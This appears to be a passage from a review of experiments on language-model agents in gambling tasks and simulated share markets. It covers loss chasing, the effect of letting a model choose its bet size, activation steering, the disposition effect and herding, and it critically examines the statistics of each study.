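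Part of the rise for free stakes is also mechanical, and that part is larger because the bets are larger. A model that loses a share $r$ of its balance and then bets the same number of dollars shows a relative rise of $r/(1-r)$ in the share it bets, which is 43 per cent if $r$ is 0.3 and 59 per cent if $r$ is 0.37. Betting aggression was 0.19 higher with free stakes than with $10 bets, which puts the typical share near 0.3. By this rough estimate, repeating the same bet after each loss could produce most of the 58 per cent rise. An agent that does this still risks a larger share of its remaining balance, which is inconsistent with a constant γ, but a rise in the share is not enough to show that losses make a model bet more dollars.

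After a win, unlike after a loss, an unchanged bet is a smaller share of the balance. If a $20 bet turns $100 into $140, another $20 bet is only 14 per cent of the balance. Yet the share staked rose by 28 per cent after a win, so in at least some games the models must have raised their dollar bets by a larger percentage than their balances had grown. Starting from a 20 per cent share, a 28 per cent rise means following a $20 bet with one of about $36. The 28 per cent figure is therefore stronger evidence of a house-money effect than the 58 per cent figure is of loss chasing.

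The 2025 version of the paper measured how often a model placed a larger dollar bet than the time before. Averaged over four models, this happened 14.5 per cent of the time after one win and 22 per cent after five wins in a row, but only 7 to 10 per cent of the time after losses. On the revised measure, losses raise stakes more than wins do. The bankruptcy figures for those four models are identical in both versions, so the reversal is probably largely due to dividing the bet by the balance, which shrinks after a loss.

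One GPT-4o-mini game in the 2025 version shows how far betting after a win can go. Holding $260, the model set itself a target of $400 and bet everything. It won, then bet all $780 and lost. (The quoted reply breaks off before it names the $260, so a reader can't check that the software recorded the bet correctly.)

### The size of a bet and the freedom to choose it

Free stakes differ from $10 bets in at least two ways, since the bets can be larger and the model chooses their size. Lee and colleagues held the maximum bet equal by comparing, for example, games in which every bet was $70 with games in which the model could bet any amount up to $70. They tested three models with limits of $10, $30, $50 and $70, using the prompt with all five extra sentences and 50 games per condition. Free stakes led to more bankruptcies in all twelve comparisons, and in ten of them the difference was larger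 than chance would easily explain. At the $70 limit, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40 per cent of games with free stakes and in none with fixed stakes. The figures were 56 and 2 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, and 62 and 20 per cent for Gemini.

The pattern disappears with the bare prompt. The two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule, and Gemini did worse with free stakes at two of the limits and better at the other two. In a larger run of GPT-4o-mini, with 1,600 games per rule, there were still gaps of 11 to 18 percentage points at limits from $30 to $70.

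Unplayed games again complicate the comparison. When every bet was $70, GPT-4o-mini played only 36 per cent of its games. Gemini's results are more informative because it played every game under both rules. It went bankrupt three times as often when it chose the amount of each bet, even though its bets then averaged $48, compared with $65 when the amount was fixed. Its games also lasted about twice as long when it chose the amount, at 5.9 rounds compared with 2.9.

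A further test on LLaMA added one freedom at a time.

| Stake rule | Bankrupt | Games with at least one bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model names one stake for the game, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model names a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 |
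| Model names a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 |

Nearly all the bankruptcies result from letting the model change its stake each round. Games in which the model never bet explain little of the difference between fixed and variable stakes. Among games with at least one bet, the bankruptcy rate is about 3 per cent when every bet is $70 and about 88 per cent when the model can change its stake up to a limit of $70.

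The bankruptcies look more like a result of persistence than of escalation. The average bet was less than half as large in the conditions with the most bankruptcies. A player who loses a compulsory $70 bet has $30 left and can continue only by staking all of it, which LLaMA usually declined to do. When it could switch to a smaller bet, it always continued, and a machine that keeps a tenth of every bet on average will eventually empty the balance of a player who keeps going. Escalation probably also contributed. In the main slot-machine games where LLaMA chose its own stakes, the share of its balance that it bet rose from round to round much more steadily than under fixed $10 bets, where the share changes only because the balance does. The four-way test covers only LLaMA, a small model and the one that went bankrupt most often.

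### Targets, invitations to play and stated odds

Lee and colleagues' second experiment uses the investment game with a safe exit and three gambles that each lose 10 per cent on average. It tests every combination of fixed or free stakes, the four bet limits and four prompts: a bare one, one that asks the model to set its own target, one that tells it to maximise its reward, and one that does both. Each model played 1,600 games.

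Setting a target raised bankruptcy from 16 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, from 6 to 33 for GPT-4.1-mini, from 21 to 42 for Claude and from 51 to 68 for Gemini. LLaMA's rate rose only from 7 to 11 per cent, and Gemma's stayed at 11. Under the two target prompts, the four larger models raised their targets during play in 37 and 29 per cent of games, even counting only amounts that the reply tied to a goal or target. This moved the stopping point that could in principle have protected the player. The bet limit mattered more than the target. With fixed stakes, bankruptcy across the six models rose from 5.8 per cent at $10 to 46.5 per cent at $70.

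In the slot-machine games where models chose their own stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5 per cent with no extra sentences in the prompt to 59 per cent with all five, averaged over four models. These prompts arguably invite play. They place the model in a casino, and a model told to maximise its reward or find a hidden pattern could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request to keep betting. If it stopped at once, the user might think it had not attempted the task.

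Two checks address this objection. Prompts that stated both the payout and the win rate led to a bankruptcy rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of extra sentences, so the information helped a little. Lee and colleagues then told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. At the $70 limit with free stakes, bankruptcies fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 15 to 0 per cent for Gemma. Gemini's losses therefore seem to come from failing to work this out unaided, or from taking the prompt as an invitation to play. LLaMA's rate fell from 82 to 47 per cent, and neither ignorance of the odds nor misunderstanding of the task explains the remaining bankruptcies.

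A prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines with hidden odds as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character, given $10,000 and told to preserve wealth, played an average of 1.1 rounds out of a possible 50. The poor character, given $50 and told to take calculated risks, played an average of 37.4 rounds and staked about 13 per cent of its starting balance each time. Dubedy interprets the difference through prospect theory, treating poverty as a kind of loss. But the characters had different instructions as well as different balances, and the instructions alone could produce the whole pattern.

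Dubedy also concludes that the model hardly learned from its results, because its ratings of the machine's risk showed almost no trend over a session. That is weak evidence, since an agent that had worked out the odds early would show no trend either. The model's fairness ratings are stronger evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, they averaged 60 for a machine that won half the time and only 54 for one that won 35 per cent of the time. Both machines paid double the stake, so on average a player would break even on the first and lose 30 per cent of the stake on the second.

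### Reading and changing the internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it produces a word. Lee and colleagues recorded the hidden states of LLaMA and Gemma at each decision. They broke these down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the betting indicators from 200 of those features, after removing what the balance and round number already predicted.

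The formula explained 17 per cent of the remaining variation in the share Gemma staked on slot-machine games, and 11 per cent for LLaMA. For loss chasing, it explained 6 per cent for Gemma and 11 per cent for LLaMA. The readout could have some use in monitoring. A simple record of the game explained 14 per cent of the variation in Gemma's slot-machine decisions, and adding the features raised this to 20 per cent. When the record was much more detailed, the features clearly improved the explanation under one way of splitting the data but added almost nothing under another.

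To test whether the features cause the bets or only predict them, Lee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over rounds in which it staked an unusually large share, given its balance and the round. They subtracted the average for rounds with unusually small stakes. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Using a technique called steering, they could add this direction to the model's computation in other games or remove it.

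Adding the direction to Gemma raised the share it staked by 4.6 percentage points per unit of strength, far outside the range of effects from twenty random directions. The effect was slightly larger after a loss than after a win. Removing the direction cut Gemma's average share from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent. In LLaMA, removing it cut the share from 21.1 to 15.9 per cent, and the effect of adding it was distinguishable from that of random directions at the highest strength.

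The features that predicted betting failed the same test. When Lee and colleagues turned the predictive formula into a direction and added it, the bets changed no more than when they added random directions. Removing it made no clear difference. Transfer between games was partial. Lee and colleagues made ten predictions about how a direction from one game would affect Gemma in that game or another, and seven were correct, one short of the eight they had set in advance as the pass mark.

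These results replace a much bolder claim from 2025, when Lee and colleagues reported that 441 individual features in LLaMA controlled its gambling and concluded that AI systems had developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level. They had run only 30 trials per condition. The 2025 version also combined the three indicators into a single "irrationality index" and emphasized that it correlated strongly with bankruptcy. That correlation is close to circular, because staking large shares of a balance on a losing game is how a player goes bankrupt. The revision drops the index and relies on the matched limits, the stepwise test of freedoms and the comparison with random directions. The two versions also print different prompts for the same figures, so anyone repeating the experiment should work from the released code. The target sentence in the 2025 version told the model to double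 its money to $200, while the one in the revision tells it to set its own target.

The title raises the question of whether language models can develop a gambling addiction, but the experiments establish only that some models, under some prompts, keep betting on a losing game until the money is gone. Loss chasing is one sign of gambling disorder, but psychiatrists diagnose the disorder from a pattern of behavior over months. Each of these games starts from an empty record, so no habit can build up from one to the next. The steering result isn't evidence of compulsion either, since any system that chooses bet sizes must represent them somehow.

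All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and none was its developer's strongest, so the figures can't show how 2026 models would play. In Rong and colleagues' poker games, most of the 2026 models entered fewer hands when they had a smaller stack, which is the opposite of chasing losses. But the experimenters had assigned the smaller stack, so the models were not reacting to a recent loss.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

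When a model loses in a slot-machine game with hidden odds, it learns something about the machine and also has less money, so its reactions to the two are mixed together. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied the learning alone, using a task without stakes or a running balance. They compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Each player made 100 choices between A and B without being told the odds, and saw after each choice what both options paid. The models received their past results either as a running conversation or as a full list in every prompt.

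In one task, option A always gives 0 points, while option B gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. People chose B 71 per cent of the time, and the models chose it 74 to 90 per cent of the time. When the gains and losses were reversed, B averaged +0.1 and was the better option, but people chose it only 28 per cent of the time and the models 14 to 49 per cent. On average, both people and models behaved as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight.

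The models and people behaved very differently from trial to trial. After B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it on the next trial and returned to it on the one after. People were most willing to choose B three trials after the loss, then grew gradually warier, as if another loss were becoming more likely. People also tended to switch after any surprise. Those who had chosen A switched to B 58 per cent of the time after seeing B lose 10 points, but 48 per cent of the time after seeing it gain. None of the models reacted this way.

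A simple rule, choosing whichever option paid more last time, matched 78 to 91 per cent of the models' choices on average and 67 per cent of people's. Because B beats A in nine trials out of ten, a player following this rule chooses B about 90 per cent of the time. The player appears to underweight the rare loss, but the rule considers only the last result, not how likely or how large a loss is. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people arrive at a similar average by looking for patterns in the sequence. Matching people's average behaviour is therefore not enough for a model to stand in for human traders. A trader that followed the models' rule would drop an asset after one bad day and buy it back after one good day.

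Under such a rule, a model would avoid risk after a loss, but most of Lee and colleagues' models usually bet again after their first loss. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Horowitz and Plonsky's players see no balance, so they have no starting sum to win back, and avoiding B for one trial doesn't end the game. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work out an average in writing, even when the prompt contained every past result. A current model that can reason before it answers might do much better.

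### Induced emotion in the Iowa Gambling Task

People's reactions to gains and losses also depend on their mood. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used the Iowa Gambling Task to look for a similar effect in language models. Psychologists introduced the task in 1994 to study patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. A player makes 100 draws from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but carry penalties that outweigh the gains, and the other two pay $50 per card and produce a net gain. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, so 60 good and 40 bad draws score +20. A low score can reflect either slow learning or an appetite for risk.

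Before the game, the model writes a short scene that would provoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness, without naming the emotion, and the scene stays in the conversation. As a check, Ho and colleagues had the same model rate how pleasant and how agitated the expressed feeling was, and its ratings roughly matched where people place these emotions. This shows that the model recognises an angry scene, but not that it is in an angry state.

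Four open models with between 4 and about 20 billion parameters then played the game using three agent designs. One design received only the list of past results, another added brief reasoning before each choice, and the last kept notes on strategy. Each combination of model and design played 18 games per emotion. No emotion had a consistent effect on the models' average scores. In a 2008 study of people, Marieke de Vries and colleagues found that a happy mood made scores rise faster early in the game.

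Ho and colleagues report effects of anger in particular cases. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept notes and had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less in the next 20 if it had written an angry scene. This pattern was statistically significant only for that model. They describe it as reduced sensitivity to penalties, but they compared total scores over blocks of 20 rounds rather than the response to each penalty.

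When Qwen2.5-7B saw only past results, anger also made it settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier. The effect (p = 0.0003) remains significant after correcting for the twelve combinations of model and design. But gpt-oss-20b settled later when angry in the same design, and settling early did not reliably lead to worse choices afterwards.

The scene appears once, before the first card, and never changes. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens if a trading agent fills its own notes with anxious or angry language as its losses build up.

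## Testing whether agents sell winners and hold losers

Shareholders choose when to realize a gain or loss, and they tend to sell shares too early when the price has risen and hold them too long when it has fallen. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman described this pattern in 1985, and economists call it the disposition effect. It is usually a mistake, because the price an investor paid does not affect how the share will perform next. The purchase price can matter for tax, but where losses reduce a tax bill, tax is a reason to sell the losers.

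### Odean's measure

A simple count of sales would be misleading. In a rising market most of an investor's shares are in gain, so most sales will be gains even if the investor picks shares to sell at random. In 1998 Terrance Odean corrected for this by dividing sales by opportunities to sell. On each day that an investor sells something, every holding counts as a gain or a loss, and as either realised (sold) or still on paper. The proportion of gains realised (PGR) and the proportion of losses realised (PLR) are then

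$$PGR = \frac{\text{realised gains}}{\text{realised gains} + \text{paper gains}}, \qquad PLR = \frac{\text{realised losses}}{\text{realised losses} + \text{paper losses}}.$$

Suppose an investor takes 30 of 100 chances to sell at a gain and 15 of 100 chances to sell at a loss. The proportion of gains realized (PGR) is 0.30, the proportion of losses realized (PLR) is 0.15, and the difference of 0.15 is the disposition effect. An investor equally willing to sell winners and losers would score about zero.

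Some researchers divide the two proportions instead, which gives 2 in this example and 1 for an investor with no bias. The choice matters when agents trade at different rates. An agent that sells 30 of 1,000 gains and 15 of 1,000 losses also has a ratio of 2, but its difference is only 0.015. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) gives a ratio of 1.50 for Odean's data on 10,000 accounts at a discount broker.

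### Other reasons to sell a winner

The usual explanation for selling winners and holding losers is prospect theory. In the earlier example, a share was priced at 15, and the investor who had paid 10 sold it while the investor who had paid 20 kept it. Many papers call this loss aversion, although that example did not depend on weighting losses more heavily than gains.

An investor may also believe that shares that have risen will fall back and shares that have fallen will recover. That belief may be wrong, but an investor who acts on it is responding to a forecast and would make the same trade whatever the purchase price.

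Rebalancing produces a similar pattern of selling winners and holding losers. An investor who wants half of a $100 portfolio in shares holds $50 of them. If the shares rise by 40 per cent, they make up $70 of $120, and the investor sells $10 worth to get back to half. If they fall by 40 per cent, they make up $30 of $80, and the investor buys $10 worth. Investors who rebalance usually sell only part of a winning position, so counting only sales of whole positions removes most of this effect.

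The last explanation is how limit orders work. An agent that buys at 15 and immediately offers to sell at 17 will complete the sale only if the price rises. Its record will show gains and no losses, even if the purchase price played no part in setting the limit. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting all the orders an agent submits, filled or not.

### Ouyang and Sui's regressions

Ouyang and Sui tested for the effect in their simulated share market, using fourteen models from 2025 or earlier. They measured whether an agent was more likely to sell in periods when its shares were at a gain. Each agent held only one kind of share, so they could not compare winners and losers within its portfolio on the same day.

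The test requires a purchase price. Agents start with four shares they never paid for, and Ouyang and Sui assign these a price of 14. When an agent buys more, Ouyang and Sui average the purchase prices, weighted by quantity. An agent that adds two shares at 17 has an average purchase price of (4 × 14 + 2 × 17) / 6 = 15. Sales leave the average unchanged. This agent is in gain if the market price at the end of the previous period was above 15.

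The outcome is whether the agent offers to sell more shares than it offers to buy. Counting submitted orders deals with the limit-order problem, although an offer to sell at 30 in a market trading at 15 then counts as much as an offer that will fill at once. The full regression is

$$\text{Sell}_{i,t} = \beta\,\text{Gain}_{i,t-1} + \lambda\,\text{Forecast}_{i,t} + \text{fixed effects} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

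β is the change in the probability of selling when agent *i* is in gain. The fixed effects account for differences in how common selling is across agents, rounds and markets. Each t-value in brackets is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 in absolute value are conventionally significant.

| Fixed effects | Effect of a gain, β | Effect of the forecast, λ | Observations |
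|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.050 (6.68) | not included | 65,303 |
| Agent, round, market | 0.039 (4.36) | not included | 65,303 |
| Agent | 0.016 (2.07) | −1.122 (−26.71) | 60,850 |
| Agent, round, market | 0.033 (3.70) | −0.606 (−14.06) | 60,850 |

In the last row, an agent with a gain is 3.3 percentage points more likely to be a net seller than it would be otherwise. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price influences whether an agent sells, independently of what the agent expects the price to do.

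The forecast control is the average of the agent's four price forecasts. Its coefficient only makes sense if the forecasts are expressed as expected returns, since one extra unit of price can't lower the probability of selling by 112 percentage points. If they are, being in gain raises the probability of selling about as much as a 5.4-percentage-point drop in expected return.

With only agent fixed effects, adding the forecast reduces β by two thirds, so what agents expect accounts for much of the simple association. With all the fixed effects, adding the forecast reduces β by only about 15 per cent. The samples also differ by some 4,500 observations, which may explain part of either change.

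The control is useful evidence against a simple belief in reversion, but an average forecast doesn't show when the agent expects the price to move. Suppose the price is 16. One agent forecasts 18 for this period and two periods ahead, then 14 for five and ten periods ahead. Another forecasts 16 throughout. Both average 16, but the first agent has a reason to wait for a better price and then sell everything.

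Rebalancing is also a possible explanation, because none of the regressions controls for how much of an agent's wealth is in shares. They don't control for cash either, and an agent that has spent all its cash can place sell orders but not buy orders.

A rise of 3.3 points could be large or small compared with the human effect, because Ouyang and Sui don't report how often agents without a gain are net sellers. If that rate is 30 per cent, a gain multiplies it by 1.1; if it is 7 per cent, by about 1.5, which is close to Odean's ratio.

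### A purchase price equal to the fundamental value

The assigned price of 14 is also the share's fundamental value, which is given in every agent's prompt. An agent that has never bought a share is therefore "in gain" exactly when the share is overpriced. Above 14, the average dividend yields less than cash, so it makes sense to sell, and below 14 it makes sense to buy.

The table compares two imaginary traders. The value trader sells when the price is above 14 and buys when it is below. The disposition trader looks only at its own purchase price.

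| Average purchase price | Market price | Value trader | Disposition trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | sells | sells |
| 14 | 12 | buys | holds |
| 17 | 16 | sells | holds |
| 12 | 13 | buys | sells |

In the first two rows, both traders are more likely to sell when they have a gain, so the regression would show a disposition effect for either of them. Only the last two rows distinguish them. Such cases can arise when an agent adds to its position. Buying four more shares at 20 brings its average purchase price to 17, while buying eight more at 11 brings it to 12.

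None of the four regressions controls for whether the price is above 14. The market effects remove each market's average level of selling, and the round effects remove the average pattern over the twenty rounds, but neither accounts for overpricing in a particular market in a particular round. Controlling for the forecast doesn't account for it either, because an agent may expect a rising price to keep rising for a while and still follow a rule of selling above 14.

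The instructions encourage agents to adopt that rule. After three practice rounds, each agent must say whether it bought above the fundamental value or sold below it, and write rules for itself, which it carries into the real market. The printed prompt shows the agent's recent trades but not its average purchase price. An agent that bought shares eight rounds ago could be influenced by the price it paid only if it had recorded that price in its notes, but every agent always sees the figure of 14. This makes the value-trader explanation more likely than the one Ouyang and Sui prefer, at least for agents that have traded little.

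The evidence from the agents' written notes is inconclusive. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the notes for signs of the disposition effect, on a scale where 0.5 means a tendency to lock in profits and 1 means a clear pattern of selling winners and holding losers. When the price was above 14, the average score was 0.06 higher for the agents' lessons and 0.018 higher for their plans. But at those prices, an agent that still holds its original shares also has a profit to lock in and a good reason to sell.

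The regression could include a fixed effect for every combination of market and round, so that it compares only agents that face the same price at the same moment but paid different amounts. This would control for the overpricing but not for the agents' plans. An agent with a high average purchase price bought during a rise, and if its notes include a plan to keep accumulating, it will go on buying for reasons unrelated to its loss. The cleanest test would be to assign purchase prices at random, telling some agents that they had paid 12 and others 18, with everything else the same.

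### Why twenty copies are not twenty traders

How strong the evidence from a t-value of 3.70 is depends on how many independent observations it is based on. Adding twenty copies of GPT-4o to an experiment gives more draws from one model, with the same training, prompt and starting portfolio, without the differences in personality that twenty more people would bring. The copies differ only through randomness in the model's output and whatever happens to them afterwards.

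Agents in the same market also see the same prices, so many of them move into gain together. The 65,303 decisions come from only about 3,200 market periods. If some feature of one price path makes every copy more likely to sell, the regression treats that single event as twenty independent observations.

Ouyang and Sui cluster their standard errors by agent. This allows for the fact that one agent's decisions in different rounds resemble each other, but it treats different agents as unrelated. A standard approximation shows how much that could matter. If *m* agents all move into gain together and the unexplained part of their selling has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

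$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the standard error rises by 70 per cent and a t-value of 3.70 falls to about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.2, the t-value falls to 1.7, which most economists would not count as significant. These correlations are illustrative, because the paper gives no estimate of the real one. Ouyang and Sui cluster by market in some other regressions, and doing the same here would be a simple improvement.

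Even that would not support a claim about language models in general, because the sample is only fourteen models, several from the same families. Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all the models, but every regression pools them. In DeepSeek V3's market, for example, the price hardly ever left 14, so almost no agent could have a gain, and the model adds almost nothing to the pooled estimate. Estimating the effect separately for each model would show whether it is general or comes from a few models in whose markets prices moved a lot.

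### Asking for a single decision

A single-decision test avoids the problem of shared prices because each run is separate. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) told three models that they had bought ten shares at 300 and held 30,000 in cash. The current price ranged from 39 per cent below the purchase price to 65 per cent above it. Each model made 100 decisions in each of four situations.

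GPT-4o sold in 97 runs when the price was at a record high and in 85 when it had fallen from an earlier peak but was still above 300. It sold in 10 runs when the price was at a record low and in 13 when it had partially recovered from an earlier low. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B behaved similarly. They sold at a gain in 84 and 87 runs, respectively, when the price was below an earlier peak, and at a loss in 26 and 7 runs when it was at a record low.

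These differences are far bigger than Ouyang and Sui's 3.3 points, but the design exaggerates them. The model had to answer buy or sell, and the prompt told it to avoid an order of zero, so it couldn't simply hold. If it didn't sell a loser, it had to buy more of it. The purchase price was also always 300, so every gain was a price rise and every loss was a price fall. A model that followed a rule of buying low and selling high would produce the same counts even if the purchase price didn't affect its decisions.

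The prompt also asked for a balanced portfolio. Shares made up between 6 and 14 per cent of the model's wealth at these prices, so an agent aiming for an even split would have bought in every situation. An agent trying to return to its starting allocation of 9 per cent would have sold after gains and bought after losses, as the models mostly did.

Hashimoto and colleagues included the earlier peaks and lows to test for a second reference point. A share at 350 is a gain for someone who paid 300 but may feel like a loss to someone who watched it reach 400. The evidence for this effect varies by model. GPT-4o's sales of winners fell from 97 to 85, more than chance would easily explain, while Qwen's hardly changed (86 and 87). Only Qwen clearly sold more losing positions after a partial recovery, in 20 runs compared with 7. A share well below its peak also looks cheaper than one at a record high,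 so GPT-4o's extra purchases could again reflect beliefs about future prices.

Hashimoto and colleagues then put Llama 3.1 8B into a full market as part of a trader they call FCLAgent. The model decides only whether to buy or sell, while a conventional formula sets the order's price and the quantity is fixed. The researchers replaced up to five of 1,000 rule-based traders with these agents and ran the market for 500 simulated days. In one run, five agents bought 2,023 times and sold 2,049 times overall, but at record highs they bought 102 times and sold 291 times. Hashimoto and colleagues sorted the trades by distance from the record high rather than by each agent's own gain, so Odean's two proportions can't be calculated from these counts.

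The researchers wanted to reproduce a pattern in real share prices, in which returns tend to be lower after a price nears its record high. For ten-day returns, the coefficient for this pattern averaged −0.073 in 18 Japanese shares. In the simulations, it was almost zero with rule-based traders alone and averaged −0.131 with five FCLAgents. All five settings that included FCLAgents gave a negative coefficient, which is encouraging. But each setting had only five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.190 in the setting with five agents, so the −0.131 average alone can't rule out a true effect of zero.

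An older approach asks the model about a hypothetical situation instead of one its own trades produced. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for 30 biases, including the disposition effect. It uses pairs of short business scenarios that are identical except for the detail meant to trigger the bias. The model answers each in a separate conversation, on a 7-point or 11-point scale. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model rated its willingness to sell at 6 for a gain and 3 for a loss, the score would be 0.5. Ratings of 4 and 1 are just as far apart but would score 0.75, so the result depends partly on how a model uses the scale.

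Malberg and colleagues found evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some of their 20 models. A matched pair can hold the share's prospects constant, which Ouyang and Sui's market doesn't. However, the model has no earlier purchase to justify and no earlier notes to follow. The models are now at least two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Instructing a model to be loss-averse

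Some researchers write the bias into the prompt and check whether the agent follows it. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 32 agents through the 2024 prices of five American shares. Each agent traded on either price trends or company accounts, and could switch styles every ten trading days. Half the agents had a loss-averse personality, with instructions to take profits early, hold or add to losing positions, and postpone major switches after losses. The other half had instructions to let winners run and cut losers.

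Li and colleagues compared the loss-averse half of the agents with the other half on a score for staying with a style after results worsened. When one agent is picked at random from each half, the loss-averse agent has the higher score 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 76 to 79 per cent of the time for the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models. The other three personality traits they tested each had a significant effect in at most one model.

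The result shows that models can follow a prompt to act loss-averse, which matters to anyone building simulated investors. It doesn't show that they are loss-averse without one, because the prompt describes almost exactly the behaviour that the score is meant to measure. Li and colleagues also ran 32 GPT-4o-mini agents without personalities and found no significant difference between randomly chosen halves of the group. This confirms that the score doesn't produce spurious differences, but the comparison couldn't detect a bias shared by all the agents.

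The score measures holding losers only indirectly. It adds up the falls in return from one ten-day block to the next whenever the agent keeps its style, then divides by the number of blocks in which it kept it. A fall in return from 6 to 2 per cent adds 4 points to the sum, even though the agent has lost no money. Agents with more volatile portfolios will tend to score higher even if they switch styles as often as the others. The significance test assumes that the agents are independent, but all 32 trade the same five shares over the same year and see how many others use each style, so the test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

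Yee and Koh tried to use personality prompts to measure biases in language models. They gave four models six investor profiles, tested 100 agents per profile for each of eight biases, and compared the results with human figures. They report a disposition-effect ratio of 0.06 under a "rational" profile and at most 0.21 under any other, compared with a human benchmark of 1.60. They describe this as a near-zero disposition effect and suggest that models lack the emotional attachment people have to their holdings.

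But Yee and Koh's appendix defines the ratio as PGR divided by PLR, with 1.0 meaning no bias. By that definition, 0.06 is a strong bias toward selling losers and holding winners, the opposite of the disposition effect. An investor who sold 3 of 100 gains and 50 of 100 losses would have that ratio. If the figure is really the difference between the two proportions, it is a small disposition effect. Yee and Koh don't report the proportions themselves, so readers can't tell whether 0.06 is a ratio or a difference.

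Yee and Koh's trick questions, which are meant to show whether a model reasons about a case or repeats a stereotype, add to the doubt. The models passed 65 to 88 per cent of those on the disposition effect. But in two of the three examples in the appendix, the correct answer is to sell the winner, which a model with the bias would also do. For one of these two, Yee and Koh list refusing to sell winners as the biased answer, which is the reverse of the disposition effect.

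The two sets of results for GPT-4o appear to conflict. In Hashimoto and colleagues' test, it sold winners between 6.5 and 10 times as often as losers, depending on which situations are compared. In Yee and Koh's, it sold losers about 17 times as readily as winners. The prompts differ enough to explain at least some of this. Yee and Koh's baseline profile describes an analytical investor who relies on expected values, so their baseline result doesn't show how the model behaves without instructions. Hashimoto and colleagues told the model to behave as an investor, displayed its unrealised gain or loss, and asked it to explain its emotion in as much detail as possible. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen differed much less from one another within Hashimoto and colleagues' test than GPT-4o's results differed between the two tests.

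## Testing whether agents follow one another

A trader who sees others buying may buy too, even when their own information suggests selling. Economists call this herding. It is easy to confuse with two other patterns in trading records. Traders can respond independently to the same news, and agents that run on the same model can act alike because they share its tendencies. If ten agents buy shares in a chip maker on the same morning, the orders alone don't show which of these happened.

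### How to tell copying from coincidence

A researcher can measure copying by running the same agents twice, once with the other traders' actions visible and once with them hidden. Suppose two agents place the same order on 45 per cent of days when the actions are hidden and on 60 per cent when they are visible. The extra 15 percentage points come from seeing the other traders' actions, while the original 45 come from shared news, a shared model and chance. To separate the effect of the news from that of the model, the researcher can give copies of one model different news, or give different models the same news.

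Hiding agents' trades from one another is not enough if their orders move the price, because an agent can infer from a rising price that others are buying. The price path then has to be the same in the runs with and without visible trades. Showing some agents randomly generated trades also helps, because an agent that copies will follow those too, and the comparison shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the orders.

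Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, ran such a test on live share prices. They gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents ran on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five groups of ten per model. One group per model worked in isolation, and agents in the other four could read one another's posts or notes.

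For each pair of agents, Fayaz and colleagues measured how much of the two accounts was invested in the same shares, excluding a fund that tracks the American market. For DeepSeek, the overlap averaged 14 per cent in the isolated group and 30 to 40 per cent in the other groups. For Grok, it was 8 per cent in isolation and 20 to 44 per cent in the three groups with message boards. But all 50 Opus agents, including the ten that worked in isolation, bought shares in the chip maker TSMC. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Without the isolated group, the agents' shared choice of TSMC would have looked like perfect herding.

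Each model had only one group per condition, so the groups' different histories could account for some of these gaps. The order in which the agents started work, which the software changed every morning, provides a cleaner test. Agents that started within a minute of each other couldn't see each other's new posts, but an agent that started later than that almost always could see the earlier agent's posts. Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. The estimated effect on that morning's orders was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

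Agents may take longer than a morning to copy one another. One Opus agent posted a plan to halve its holding in a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2 per cent behind the market in a day while other sectors rallied. Five others restated it within 80 minutes, and eventually all ten included it in their reasoning or notes. This evidence comes from case studies, so it is weaker than the comparison of starting times.

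### An information cascade

Copying others can be sensible. Suppose a share is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and traders act one at a time. Each receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two traders get good signals and buy. The third gets a bad signal but can work out from the purchases what the first two saw. The odds that the share is worth 100 are then

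$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}.$$

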